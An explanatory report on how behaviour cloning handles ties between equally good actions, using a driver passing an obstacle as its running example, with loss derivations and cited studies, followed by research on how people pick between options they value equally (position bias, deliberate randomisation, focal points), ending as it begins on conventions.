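# Behaviour cloning when several actions are equally good, and why it misses how people choose

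## Behaviour cloning and ties between equally good actions

Behaviour cloning is a machine learning method for teaching a system to act by example. Someone records what an expert did in many situations, and a training program adjusts the system until it produces the expert's action in each of those situations. Engineers train self-driving cars and robot arms this way, and language models learn from expert-written answers on the same principle during one stage of their training. The method has difficulty when an expert had several equally good options and simply took one, because the record contains only the option taken.

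A driver meets an obstacle on a wide road. Passing on the left and passing on the right are equally good, but going straight means a crash. In ten recorded passes, the driver goes left seven times and right three times. A driver who tossed a fair coin at every pass would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so the record is only weak evidence of a preference for the left.

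### Policies, rewards and acceptable actions

The *situation*, written $s$, is whatever the driver faces at the moment of choice, and the *action* $a$ is what the driver does about it. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each situation, an action or a probability for each action, so that $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking $a$ in $s$. The driver has a policy too. If the ten passes are representative, it gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number for how good an action is in a situation: say 1 for getting past the obstacle on either side and 0 for hitting it. The *acceptable set* then holds every action with the highest reward available:

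$$A^*(s) = \arg\max_{a} r(s,a)$$

For the driver, this set is {left, right}. In looser use, the set also includes actions that are merely good enough. A *tie* is a situation in which, by the expert's own standard, the set has more than one member.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition for questions with more than one right answer. In one of its examples, a mathematics problem can have millions of valid written solutions that differ in approach, detail, wording and punctuation, and whoever writes the model answer picks one of them.

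A behaviour cloning system learns from pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, each a situation and the action the expert took there. Its training data includes neither the reward nor the acceptable set. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the wider field, calls the expert's action a "hard label". At a crossroad, for example, the label is "turn right". A soft label would be something like "80% right, 20% left", which human experts do not provide.

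### The two usual losses

Training needs a *loss*, a number that measures how far the policy is from the recorded actions and that the training program pushes down. Where actions are continuous quantities such as a steering angle, the usual choice, according to *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025), is the mean squared error. The policy outputs one action $f(s)$ per situation, and over $N$ recorded pairs the loss is

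$$L_{\text{sq}}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

The loss is the squared gap between the policy's action and the expert's, averaged over the record. The policy with the lowest possible loss outputs the average of the expert's actions in each situation. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* for a robot that must go round an obstacle. The average of a left and a right detour runs into the obstacle.

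The other loss suits policies that give probabilities:

$$L_{\text{log}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to each action the expert took, so it is large when the policy gave those actions low probability. Minimising it is the same as *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the policy under which the recorded actions were most probable. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that, with unlimited data, this also minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's choices and the policy's, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Minimising log loss therefore trains the policy to match how often the driver takes each action, and on the ten passes the loss is lowest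 for a policy that goes left 70% of the time.

Squared error is a special case of log loss in which the policy's probability can have only one peak. If the policy spreads its probability in a bell curve of fixed width around $f(s)$, its log loss is the squared error up to constants.

Neither formula contains $r$. When the recorded action is a left pass, log loss is the same whether the policy puts its remaining probability on passing right or on crashing. Squared error is even lower for the crash than for a right pass, because straight ahead is closer to left than right is.

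### Where the method came from

The difficulty is about as old as the method. *ALVINN*, a 1988 paper by Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University, described a neural network that steered a converted van from camera and range-finder input. Pomerleau reported that at a fork in the road the network might output two widely different directions, one for each branch, and that the steering then often swung between them. The network had learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, so a human driver's habits did not cause the problem. In 1991, Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described a version that learned by imitating a person. After watching someone steer for about five minutes, it could drive at up to 20 miles per hour.

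The term "behaviour cloning" comes from a related group of researchers, who were copying the skills of people balancing poles, operating cranes and flying simulated aircraft. In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko (1997) credits Donald Michie with coining it in 1993.

### Four reasons why demonstrations vary

A record of seven lefts and three rights can come about in at least four ways, and only one of them is a tie.

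The driver may have been *indifferent*, meaning that both sides were equally good and something unimportant, or nothing at all, settled the choice each time. An experiment can guarantee indifference. In *IIFL* (2023), Datta, Hoque and colleagues had a program demonstrate a route round a large block 100 times, choosing the upper or lower path at random with equal probability, so there was no reason behind any of the choices. Researchers can seldom be sure of that with a human expert.

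The passes could also have come from two drivers, one who always keeps left and made seven of them, and another who always keeps right and made three. Neither driver was indifferent, and the variety appears only when someone pools their records. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, recount a study in which three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times in a simulator. A pilot can hold a steady altitude with the throttle or by constantly adjusting the elevators. Because pilots differ in such ways, the researchers built a separate autopilot from each one's data. Different styles also need not be equally good. Bain and Sammut call using the throttle the preferred way to hold altitude.

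A third possibility is that the driver knew something the learner does not. Perhaps on three of the ten days the driver meant to turn right just beyond the obstacle. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, discuss this for cars at intersections, where the camera image cannot reveal which way the driver will turn. They write the expert's action as $a = E(o, h)$, a function of the observation $o$ and of a hidden state $h$, such as the intended destination. Their remedy is to give the learner part of $h$ as a command, for instance "turn right at the next intersection". Peng and colleagues' robot data have the same feature. The planning program that produced the demonstrations saw the whole map, while the learner sees a square of three metres by three around the robot, so two passages that look interchangeable from inside the square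 may not have been so for the planner. (Planners of that type also search partly at random, so some of the variety in those data is probably closer to coin-tossing.)

Behaviour cloning goes wrong when it treats choices that depend on hidden information as ties between equally good actions. A car that copied the mixture of turns in its training data as if the turns were random might steer well but still "wander the streets, making arbitrary decisions at intersections", as Codevilla and colleagues put it.

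Finally, the three right-hand passes may have been mistakes. The right side might have had a soft shoulder after all, which the driver misjudged three times without having an accident. Pomerleau worried that the human driver would sometimes steer wrongly, so he replaced some of the stored training examples at random to keep bad ones from accumulating. Bain and Sammut found many spurious actions in the pilots' logs, caused by inconsistency and lapses of attention. Pruning the fine branches of the learned decision rules removed most of the effect, and the resulting autopilot flew very smoothly. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) separates random flaws from structured ones. Pruning works for scattered mistakes, but a demonstrator who makes the same mistake every time produces a pattern as regular as any preference.

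These cases can look the same in the data. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) measures variety by grouping the recorded situations into ten clusters and the actions into another ten, then calculating how often the situations in a cluster are paired with that cluster's most common kind of action. A value of 1 means the kind of action is always the same, and 0.1 means there is no pattern. The ten passes would score 0.7 under all four explanations. Datta and colleagues describe one person's variety and the differences between several people as "indistinguishable from a data-centric perspective". That is true if the data contains only pairs of situations and actions, but a column with the driver's name would often be enough to tell the two apart.

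In practice, too, it can be hard to tell ties from errors. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) reports a test with 60 demonstrations of a robot picking up a pot: 20 by the left handle, 20 by the right, and 20 faulty ones. Two methods, BED and DemInf, identified all the faulty demonstrations. Others put the left-handle and right-handle demonstrations into separate clusters, just as they separated the faulty ones. These other methods could only recognise a faulty demonstration by its difference from the rest, and a good alternative also differs from the rest. It is harder to determine whether any amount of observation can distinguish indifference from preference.

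### Doing the task as well, or choosing in the same way

How a learner should treat the three right-hand passes depends on the clone's purpose, and people often confuse two different goals. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis observe that even the definition of imitation learning leaves open how closely the learner should match the expert, since the exact path matters in some cases and any path to a similar result is enough in others.

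One goal is to match the expert's *value*, meaning the average reward a policy earns over the situations it meets:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\,[\,r(s,a)\,]$$

A clone $\hat\pi$ meets this goal if $V(\hat\pi) \ge V(\pi_E) - \varepsilon$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\varepsilon$ is a small shortfall. The other goal is to match the expert's *distribution of choices*, so that $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$ is close to $\pi_E(a \mid s)$ for every action.

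A policy that always goes left never crashes, so its value is 1, the same as the driver's, and it fully meets the first goal. But it copies the driver's choices poorly. It goes left with probability 1 and right with probability 0, while the driver's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Its log loss on the ten passes is infinite, the worst possible score, because it gave zero probability to going right, which the driver did three times.

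A clone that matches the expert's distribution of choices also matches its value, but the reverse need not hold. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the clone's shortfall in value can never exceed the total variation distance between its choices and the expert's, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any set of outcomes. A clone that reproduces the 70–30 split exactly will therefore also drive perfectly. Joshi and colleagues use this bound to explain why maximum likelihood can succeed. However, matching the distribution requires the learner to work out how this particular expert picks among right answers, which the task does not need, and Joshi and colleagues argue that guarantees for it rest on strong assumptions about the expert. They aim only to match the expert's value, and write, "We do not require matching the distribution". Ke, Choudhury and colleagues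 (2019) had made a similar argument for robots in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, that in many tasks it is enough to imitate any one of the expert's ways of acting.

For other purposes, the pattern of choices matters most. A simulation meant to reproduce real traffic is of little use if every car passes on the left when real drivers pass on both sides.

An old case shows that a clone can do a task well without acting like the person it copies. Bratko's paper already distinguished clones that perform a task reliably from clones that help to make the operator's skill explicit. It describes a student, Andrej Zalar, who had learned to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart by switching a force between left and right. From two of his runs, a learning program derived a controller that did the job rather well, but it reversed the force about five times as often as Zalar did,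 and its motion looked more like a textbook controller's than like his. A score for task success would not have shown these differences. This is only one student, and ties may not explain the differences, since the program used only the current state of the cart and pole, while people doing this task also rely on what happened just before.

There are three views on how to fix this. The first is that the problem lies in policies that can give only one answer, so the model should be able to assign probability to both left and right without assigning any to the actions in between. The second is that the learner should work out which actions are acceptable and take any of them, regardless of the expert's habits. The third is that the way a person breaks ties is itself worth learning, because a system meant to choose as that person does will otherwise break ties in its own way.

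## How a clone goes wrong when the expert had no preference

Suppose the driver had no preference, and something like a coin toss settled each of the ten passes. A pass on the left counts as −1, a pass on the right as +1, and driving straight at the obstacle as 0. The car gets by only if it is at least 0.5 to one side. A clone that learns from the seven lefts and three rights can still go wrong in five ways. Some make it crash or waver between sides, while others leave it driving well but choosing differently from the driver.

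### Averaging

A clone trained with squared error outputs a single number $f$ for this situation. Its average loss on the ten passes is

$$0.7(f+1)^2 + 0.3(f-1)^2 = f^2 + 0.8f + 1$$

The slope of this curve is $2f + 0.8$, which is zero at $f = -0.4$, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.84. Nobody drove there, and a car at −0.4 hits the obstacle. Always passing on the left is safe, but its loss is 1.2, higher even than the loss of 1 for driving straight.

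The value −0.4 is the mean of the ten recorded actions. To see why squared error always leads there, let $\bar a = \mathbb{E}[a \mid s]$ be the average of the expert's actions in situation $s$, known as the *conditional mean*. Write $f - a$ as $(f - \bar a) + (\bar a - a)$ and square it. The cross term drops out, because $\bar a - a$ averages to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-a)^2 \mid s] = (f - \bar a)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(a \mid s)$$

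The variance does not depend on $f$, so training can reduce only the first term, which is zero exactly when $f = \bar a$. More data does not help. Even with unlimited demonstrations from a driver who picks a side by tossing a fair coin, the clone's output settles at 0, the middle of the obstacle.

In a toy problem in *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), the valid actions lie near −1 and +1, and squared-error regression predicts zero. Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, built a simulated claw machine in which the demonstrator was a program that picked at random from the points that would grab a toy. A clone trained on that program's choices with squared error can aim between two toys. Datres and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, which can often reach the same point with quite different joint angles. The average of two such sets of angles may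 not reach that point.

Averaging does not always cause a collision. If the driver had gone left eight times in ten, the mean would be −0.6, which clears the obstacle, though more narrowly than anyone drove. Machado and Antonelo (2026) note in *Diffusion-2BC* that a finite network may also settle on one of the options instead of the mean. Training with absolute error, $|f - a|$, leads to the median, which is −1 for those ten passes. It fails on an even split, because every $f$ from −1 to +1 then has the same loss and training does not push the policy away from the obstacle.

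Yang (2026), in *ElevateHead*, tested when this does damage, using a simulated task of reaching a goal past an obstacle. Yang compared absolute-error regression with five kinds of policy that sample an action from a learned distribution. When all the demonstrations took one route, the two approaches did about equally well. When the demonstrations took two routes, the sampling policies' success rate was 72 percentage points higher. The gap disappeared when the average of the two routes also reached the goal, and it shrank when a small offset in the starting position gave a clue to which route to take.

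The size of the effect is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 32 to 93 points), and Yang's forecasts of where it would appear on other robot tasks were wrong, including on all six datasets of one standard benchmark. On another task, policies trained with squared error went from never succeeding to always succeeding when they chose again every 2 steps instead of every 10. One likely reason is that once the clone drifts slightly to one side, it is in a situation where nearly all the demonstrations went the same way.

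### Copying the tally

A clone trained with log loss copies the 70:30 split instead of averaging the two actions, so it avoids the obstacle. But the driver was choosing at random with equal odds, so the clone will go left 70% of the time when the driver's future rate is 50%.

Ten passes are far too few to show a preference. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten fair coin tosses, 352 (34%) contain at least seven heads or at least seven tails. Estimating the driver's share of lefts to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take nearly 400 passes of the same obstacle. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probability of going left is 0.7, whether the driver went left seven times in ten or 700 times in 1,000, although only the larger record would be good evidence of a preference.

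Real records often have even fewer demonstrations per situation, because a robot may never meet exactly the same situation twice. With one demonstration per situation, the tally is 1:0, and the loss for that situation is lowest when the model gives the recorded action probability 1. A flexible model that can tell the situations apart can get close to that in all of them at once. It then gives nearly all the probability to whatever the expert happened to do, as if that action were required, an error called *over-replication* in this report.

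In one of Yang's experiments, a simulated robot had to push an object into line from either the inside or the outside, and each demonstration had a different arrangement of objects. Yang measured how undecided the network was between the kinds of movement it had learned, on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (evenly spread). The median was 0.003, even though the arrangement was almost no help in predicting which side a demonstration used. Predictions based on the five most similar demonstrations were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50.0% for always naming the more common side.

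Yang then trained the network on the mix of choices in the ten nearest demonstrations, so that it no longer had a single choice to memorise. The clone now treated the choice as open in 59% of episodes, up from 3%. Its success rate did not detectably change, as expected if both ways of pushing were about equally good.

### Always taking the likeliest action

A policy gives probabilities, and a designer has to decide how the clone turns them into an action. The clone can *sample*, which means drawing an action at random with those probabilities, or it can be *greedy* and always take the most likely one. A greedy clone turns a 70:30 split into 100:0, and it does the same to 51:49. If a driver picks a side by tossing a fair coin, ten choices will split exactly evenly only about a quarter of the time. The other three quarters of the time, a greedy clone trained on those choices will always take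 the side that happened to come up more often.

Designers may still choose greedy output because it can improve a clone's driving, even though the clone no longer resembles the driver. A learned policy usually leaves a little probability on bad actions. If it gives crashing a 1% probability at each obstacle, a clone that samples has only a 37% chance of getting past 100 obstacles unharmed, while a greedy one passes them all.

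Pearce and colleagues tried a compromise with a diffusion model, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Their method draws several candidate actions and picks the one where the candidates are most densely clustered. In the claw game this removed the stray grabs, and the clone still chose from both groups of valid actions, though with less variety within each. But rules of this kind favour the more common action. If a clone drew ten candidates from a policy that goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, then took the more common direction and split ties evenly, it would go left about 90% of the time.

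A clone can also err in the opposite direction, by choosing unusual actions too often. This happened when Pearce and colleagues used classifier-free guidance to choose actions. The technique comes from image generators, where it makes a picture fit its caption more closely. Applied to actions, it favoured those that were peculiar to the current picture over those that were common across many pictures.

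### Losing track of earlier choices

Now suppose that the record comes from many people, half of whom always keep left and half of whom always keep right. At any one fork the tally is 50:50, and a clone that samples left and right equally often is exactly correct. Send it through four forks in a row, though, and it stays on one side throughout with probability

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^4 + \left(\tfrac12\right)^4 = \tfrac18$$

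Each person in the record stays on one side, but seven times in eight the clone mixes the two sides in a way that nobody drove. With ten forks, it does so 511 times in 512. More data cannot fix this, because the clone's policy is *Markovian*, meaning that it depends only on the current situation. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) that human experts are never Markovian, because people draw on their earlier actions and on preferences and information that the record leaves out.

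Switching sides does no harm to the driving if the forks are separate obstacles, but it does when one manoeuvre takes many decisions. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a line of places where reaching either end counts as success. The demonstrator picks a direction at random at the start and keeps it. Many demonstrations together include both left and right moves from each place between the ends, so a memoryless clone wanders back and forth at random. With 1,000 places, the demonstrator always arrives within 1,000 steps. After the same number of steps, a walker who tosses a fair coin at every step is typically only about 32 places from the start, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps.

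One remedy is to make the clone commit to a route. It can predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of actions, and carry out the whole sequence before it decides again, though it can still change route between chunks. Or it can pick a route once and hold it. On Yang's obstacle task with varied starting positions, one version of the clone held a route in only 22% of episodes. When it planned again at every step, it changed route an average of 1.38 times per episode. After Yang corrected the rule for deciding when a choice was open, the clone held a route in 81% of episodes, the average fell to 0.35 changes per episode, and success in that setting rose from 74% to 91%. Yang chose the correction on this same task, so the gain elsewhere may be smaller.

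Another remedy is to give the policy memory, but the evidence on whether this helps conflicts. Zeng and colleagues found that once a robot's policy could use a long enough history of observations, it did best when it chose a new action at every step, and it didn't need to carry out long sequences of actions without checking new observations. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) gave a simulated robot's policy the previous 24 states as well as the current one. The policy matched the demonstrations more closely but could perform worse, even with unlimited new demonstrations.

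Many standard tests may not require persistence. Lazzati and colleagues compared ordinary chunks of ten actions with a version that drew each of the ten separately, which breaks any link between them. Drawing the actions separately changed success by less than half a percentage point on four sets of simulated tasks and raised it by about four points on a fifth. Their policies had shown little sign of choosing between distinct alternatives, so there were few choices to stick to.

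### Fitting noise

Suppose that $K$ actions are equally good, that the expert picks among them with equal probability, and that nothing the clone can observe predicts the pick. If the clone gives the actions probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_K$, its expected log loss on a new pick is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log q_k \;\ge\; \log K$$

The inequality holds because the average of the logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the average of the $q_k$ is at most $1/K$. Equality holds only when every $q_k$ is $1/K$. With natural logarithms, the lower bound is 0.693 for two equally good actions and 2.303 for ten.

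Training loss can fall below the floor because the training program scores the clone on the same picks it was trained on. At a true tie, any reduction below the floor comes from memorising chance results. The clone that copied the 7:3 tally has a loss of 0.611 on the ten passes. On new passes by the same coin-tossing driver, its expected loss is 0.780, which is worse than the 0.693 of a clone that gives both options equal probability.

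A network that is given a whole camera image can memorise far more. Suppose each image has 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, such as a parked van or a shadow on the road, each as random as a coin toss. Any one feature has a 1 in 512 chance of matching all ten picks, either directly or in reverse, so there is an 86% chance that at least one feature does. A clone that learns such a feature can fit all ten picks with a rule such as "go left if there is a van", which brings its training loss close to zero.

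This is closely related to *causal confusion*, in which a clone treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driving well but drives badly, because the light now depends on the clone's own braking. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot that should attend to a cup learns the position of a nearby bowl instead, and fails when the two no longer move together.

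In the braking example, the driver brakes for a real reason, perhaps a pedestrian in the road, and more varied data could reveal it. An indifferent driver's choice of side has no cause in the scene, so any feature that seems to predict it is irrelevant. A clone may still learn a false rule from such a feature, such as going left when there is a van. The rule is harmless while both sides are open, but the clone may also follow it when the left side is closed.

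Persistent choices make it harder to separate real causes from false ones. If someone always keeps left, their last choice does predict their next, and a clone with memory can properly use that. But the same input also lets the clone repeat its previous action whatever happens, an error that *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes as latching. When de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in the video game Pong, the clone predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored lower in play. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a network that received the car's past positions predicted human driving better but had almost twice as many collisions. So a low loss, even on held-out demonstrations, doesn't prove that a clone has learned what the expert was responding to.

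Fitting noise does not always hurt performance. In two of Park and Levine's simulated robot tasks, the clones generally kept performing as well or better while their loss on held-out demonstrations rose. Park and Levine suggest, but did not directly test, that an overfitted clone stays close to the nearest recorded demonstration and so avoids straying into unfamiliar situations. That would make sense when several actions are equally good, because a clone that has memorised how one driver passed a similar obstacle will copy a good pass.

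### When cloning handles ties correctly

Cloning avoids these errors and reproduces an indifferent expert's choices if the training uses log loss, the policy can represent any split between the options, and the data includes many demonstrations of each situation, or of situations similar enough to pool. The clone must also sample from the policy instead of always taking the most likely action. If the expert's choices depend on earlier ones, the policy must have access to those earlier choices.

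Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a guarantee of this kind for value. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the learner can choose from, and suppose that it contains the expert's own policy $\pi_E$. The learner sees $n$ complete demonstrations and picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the lowest log loss. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and $R$, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with high probability

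$$V(\pi_E) - V(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $V$ is now the average total reward over a run, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". With a million candidate policies, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 13.8, so some 1,400 demonstrations bring the shortfall down to about 1% of $R$, again up to that constant. Earlier analyses of cloning had an extra factor for the length of the run. Foster and colleagues also cover experts who choose at random, with a more complicated bound that depends on a variance.

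The hardest condition to meet is that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, including how this driver breaks ties. Without it, maximum likelihood can fail outright (see the second view). If the driver tosses a fair coin, a single probability, 0.5, describes the tie-breaking. But if the choice of side depends on habit, mood and what happened at the last obstacle, $\Pi$ may have to be enormous, and the number of demonstrations needed grows with $\log|\Pi|$.

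## How people choose between options they value equally

So far, we have assumed that an indifferent driver chooses at random, with equal probability for each option. But when real people have no reason to prefer one option, their choice can still depend on where the options are, what they chose last time and what they expect other people to choose.

### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in a 1977 paper, *Picking and Choosing*. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people *choose* when they take an option because they prefer it. They *pick* when they are indifferent between the options but take one anyway, like a shopper facing a row of identical soup cans. Ullmann-Margalit later gave the example of a guest offered a bowl of seemingly identical candies, who may take only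 one and would rather have one than none. A guest who didn't care about having a candy would not need to pick. In the philosophical story, Buridan's donkey faces the same situation with two equal piles of hay, and starves because it cannot act without a reason to prefer one.

The 1977 paper defends picking as rational in three kinds of case, which Ben-Menahem (2020) sets out in *Changing one's mind*. In the first, the options are alike, as with the soup cans, so the shopper loses nothing by taking any of them. In the second, the options differ but the person can't tell which is better, as with two identical-looking doors, one of which hides a treasure. In the third, the person could find reasons to prefer one option but may sensibly pick any of them to save the effort of comparing, as when booking a hotel. In that case, even the traveller may not know whether the hotels were equally good,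 and a record of the booking won't show it.

Stone argues in *The Concept of Picking* that when reasons don't settle a choice, a person has to rely on some causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. He distinguishes this from tossing a coin, which is a formal procedure. Tossing a coin doesn't remove the need to pick, because someone still has to decide whether heads means left or right. Decision theory doesn't favour any of these processes. Icard notes in *Why Be Random?* that any way of breaking the tie is acceptable, random or not, so finding out how people pick requires experiments.

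### Taking the one on the right

In the best-known experiment, described in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one.

None of the shoppers mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether it could have mattered, almost everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson were not sure why the effect occurred, but suggested that shoppers may be used to looking at several items before choosing one, which favours the items they see last.

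These shoppers were not quite picking, because the question implied that one pair was better. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani avoided that suggestion in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* by watching people help themselves. They recorded which of three bins customers in a campus cafeteria took chopsticks from, and how fast supermarket shoppers took identical products from neighbouring rows on the shelves. They, too, report a bias to the right. The direction may depend on the setting, though, since other psychologists have found that people favour the middle of a row or whatever they meet first.

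A feature can therefore predict a person's picks without being a reason for them. The position of the stockings affects what shoppers take, whereas the parked van only happens to match the coin-tossing driver's choices. A clone that learned to take the right-most pair would predict shoppers better than one that chose evenly, but it would be wrong to infer that stockings on the right are better. Asking the shoppers would not have exposed this mistake, because they sincerely gave other reasons.

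### Changing the answer on purpose

Position effects make picks more predictable, but some people vary their choices deliberately, as Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) found in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*. They asked 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to choose between pairs of lotteries with prizes in tokens worth 5 cents each. In one pair, the safer lottery gave a 75% chance of 38 tokens and a 25% chance of 77, while the riskier one gave an equal chance of 16 or 94. The riskier lottery was worth more on average (55 tokens against 47.75), so neither was obviously better for someone who dislikes risk. Agranov and Ortoleva called such questions hard, and they also asked questions in which one lottery was clearly better.

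In one part of the experiment, students saw the same questions again after a gap, without warning. In another, they saw each question three times in a row and knew this beforehand from the instructions. Only one randomly selected round counted for payment, so students could not collect a mix of winnings.

When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question. Even when the repetitions came in a row, 71% did, almost entirely on the hard questions. In these consecutive repetitions, the median student spent 7 seconds on a hard question the first time and 2 seconds on each repeat, about as long as it takes to move the mouse, so students were not thinking the question through again each time. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had switched between consecutive repetitions said they had done so on purpose, often to spread their risk,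 and only one person gave indifference as the reason.

Agranov and Ortoleva reject indifference as the general explanation too. If students switched because they were indifferent, they should have switched mostly between lotteries worth almost the same. But 48% switched on the pair above, whose average payouts differ by 7.25 tokens, and only 38% on a pair with equal averages. In some rounds the students could also pay one token to have the computer toss a coin, and 29% did so at least once, although someone indifferent between two lotteries has nothing to gain by paying for a coin toss.

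The effect extends beyond small bets. When Agranov and Ortoleva raised the stakes tenfold for 26 students at the California Institute of Technology, half changed their answer when asked the same question three times. In other tests, 34% of 47 students did the same when choosing between sums of money paid at different dates, and 42% of 57 students did so when dividing money among themselves and two others. In a later experiment, reported in *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), Agranov and Ortoleva let people mix a fixed option with one whose value varied from row to row. Most people chose to randomise in most rows, over a very wide range of values. A record of someone choosing both options is therefore poor evidence that they valued them about equally.

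Economists disagree about why people mix options. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate three explanations, and attributed most of the mixing to randomness in choice itself. A taste for mixtures, or an inability to compare the options, accounted for only a small share. This result is hard to reconcile with what the students said about their own motives, although Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers gives reason not to rely on such statements.

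None of these students behaved like a fair coin, either. If everyone had tossed one at each repetition, three quarters would have given at least one different answer on any given question, because three tosses come out all the same only a quarter of the time. The actual share on the four hard questions that appeared three times in a row was between 33% and 48%. So on each question most people stuck with their first answer, even though most people switched somewhere. (Some of those who stuck may simply have preferred that lottery.)

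The 80 students also differed a good deal. Five never changed an answer, and another 18 did so only when the repetitions were far apart. Forty-nine of the 80 switched in both parts of the experiment, and their switching never led them to take a lottery that was worse in every respect. The tendency to switch seems to be partly a personal trait. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) surveyed the evidence in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* and report that a person's desire to randomise in one domain is correlated with the same desire in others.

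### Picking what someone else will pick

In the studies so far, it made no difference to anyone else what a person took. Things change when two people gain only if they pick the same option. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book first published in 1960, asked people to name heads or tails, knowing that they and an unseen partner would both win a prize if their answers matched. Neither answer is better in itself. Yet 36 people named heads and only 6 named tails. Two people drawn at random from that group would match with probability

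$$\left(\tfrac{36}{42}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{6}{42}\right)^2 \approx 0.76$$

compared with 0.5 if they had picked evenly. Schelling's other puzzles worked in the same way. Of 41 people asked to tick the same one of sixteen squares, 24 ticked the upper left corner. More than half of those who had to meet a stranger somewhere in New York, with no chance to agree on a place, went to the information booth at Grand Central Station. Nearly everyone chose noon.

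Schelling called such answers *focal points*. They stand out, and each person can expect the other to notice them. Which answers stand out depends on the person, and Schelling thought Grand Central might have been popular because his respondents were in New Haven, Connecticut. He also described his sample as unscientific.

People sometimes choose a focal point even when they would prefer to match on another option. In another version of the heads-or-tails game, matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, while matching on tails reversed the amounts. Of the 22 players who would have earned more by matching on tails, 15 chose heads.

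Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, ran a more careful test with a comparison group. Some people could answer questions such as "Name any flower" however they liked. Others had to try to give the same answer as an unknown partner. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, tabulates the results:

| Request | Top answers when answering freely | Top answers when matching a partner |
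|---|---|---|
| Any flower | rose 35%, daffodil 14% | rose 67%, daisy 13% |
| Any colour | blue 39%, red 33% | red 59%, blue 28% |
| Any year | 1971 8%, 1990 and 2000 7% each | 1990 61%, 2000 11% |
| Any positive number | 7 11%, 2 10% | 1 40%, 7 14% |

People's answers are uneven even when they choose freely, but having to match changes which answers they favour. Blue was the most common colour when people answered freely, and red when they had to match. The share choosing the number 1 rose from under 5% to 40% when they had to match. A clone trained on people's free answers would therefore poorly predict what the same people do when they need to coordinate, even though the options are identical.

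Following a focal point is not obviously rational. Geurts recounts the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's objection that the fact that an option stands out gives a player no reason to take it unless the other player will take it too. Because the other player faces the same problem, she argues, the reasoning never reaches a firm starting point. Geurts replies that this standard of rationality is too strict, and that the account may in any case describe correctly what people do.

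### When a pick becomes a convention

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work and asked how an arbitrary solution can become one that everybody has reason to follow. Sugden points out in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* that many of the key ideas go back to David Hume.

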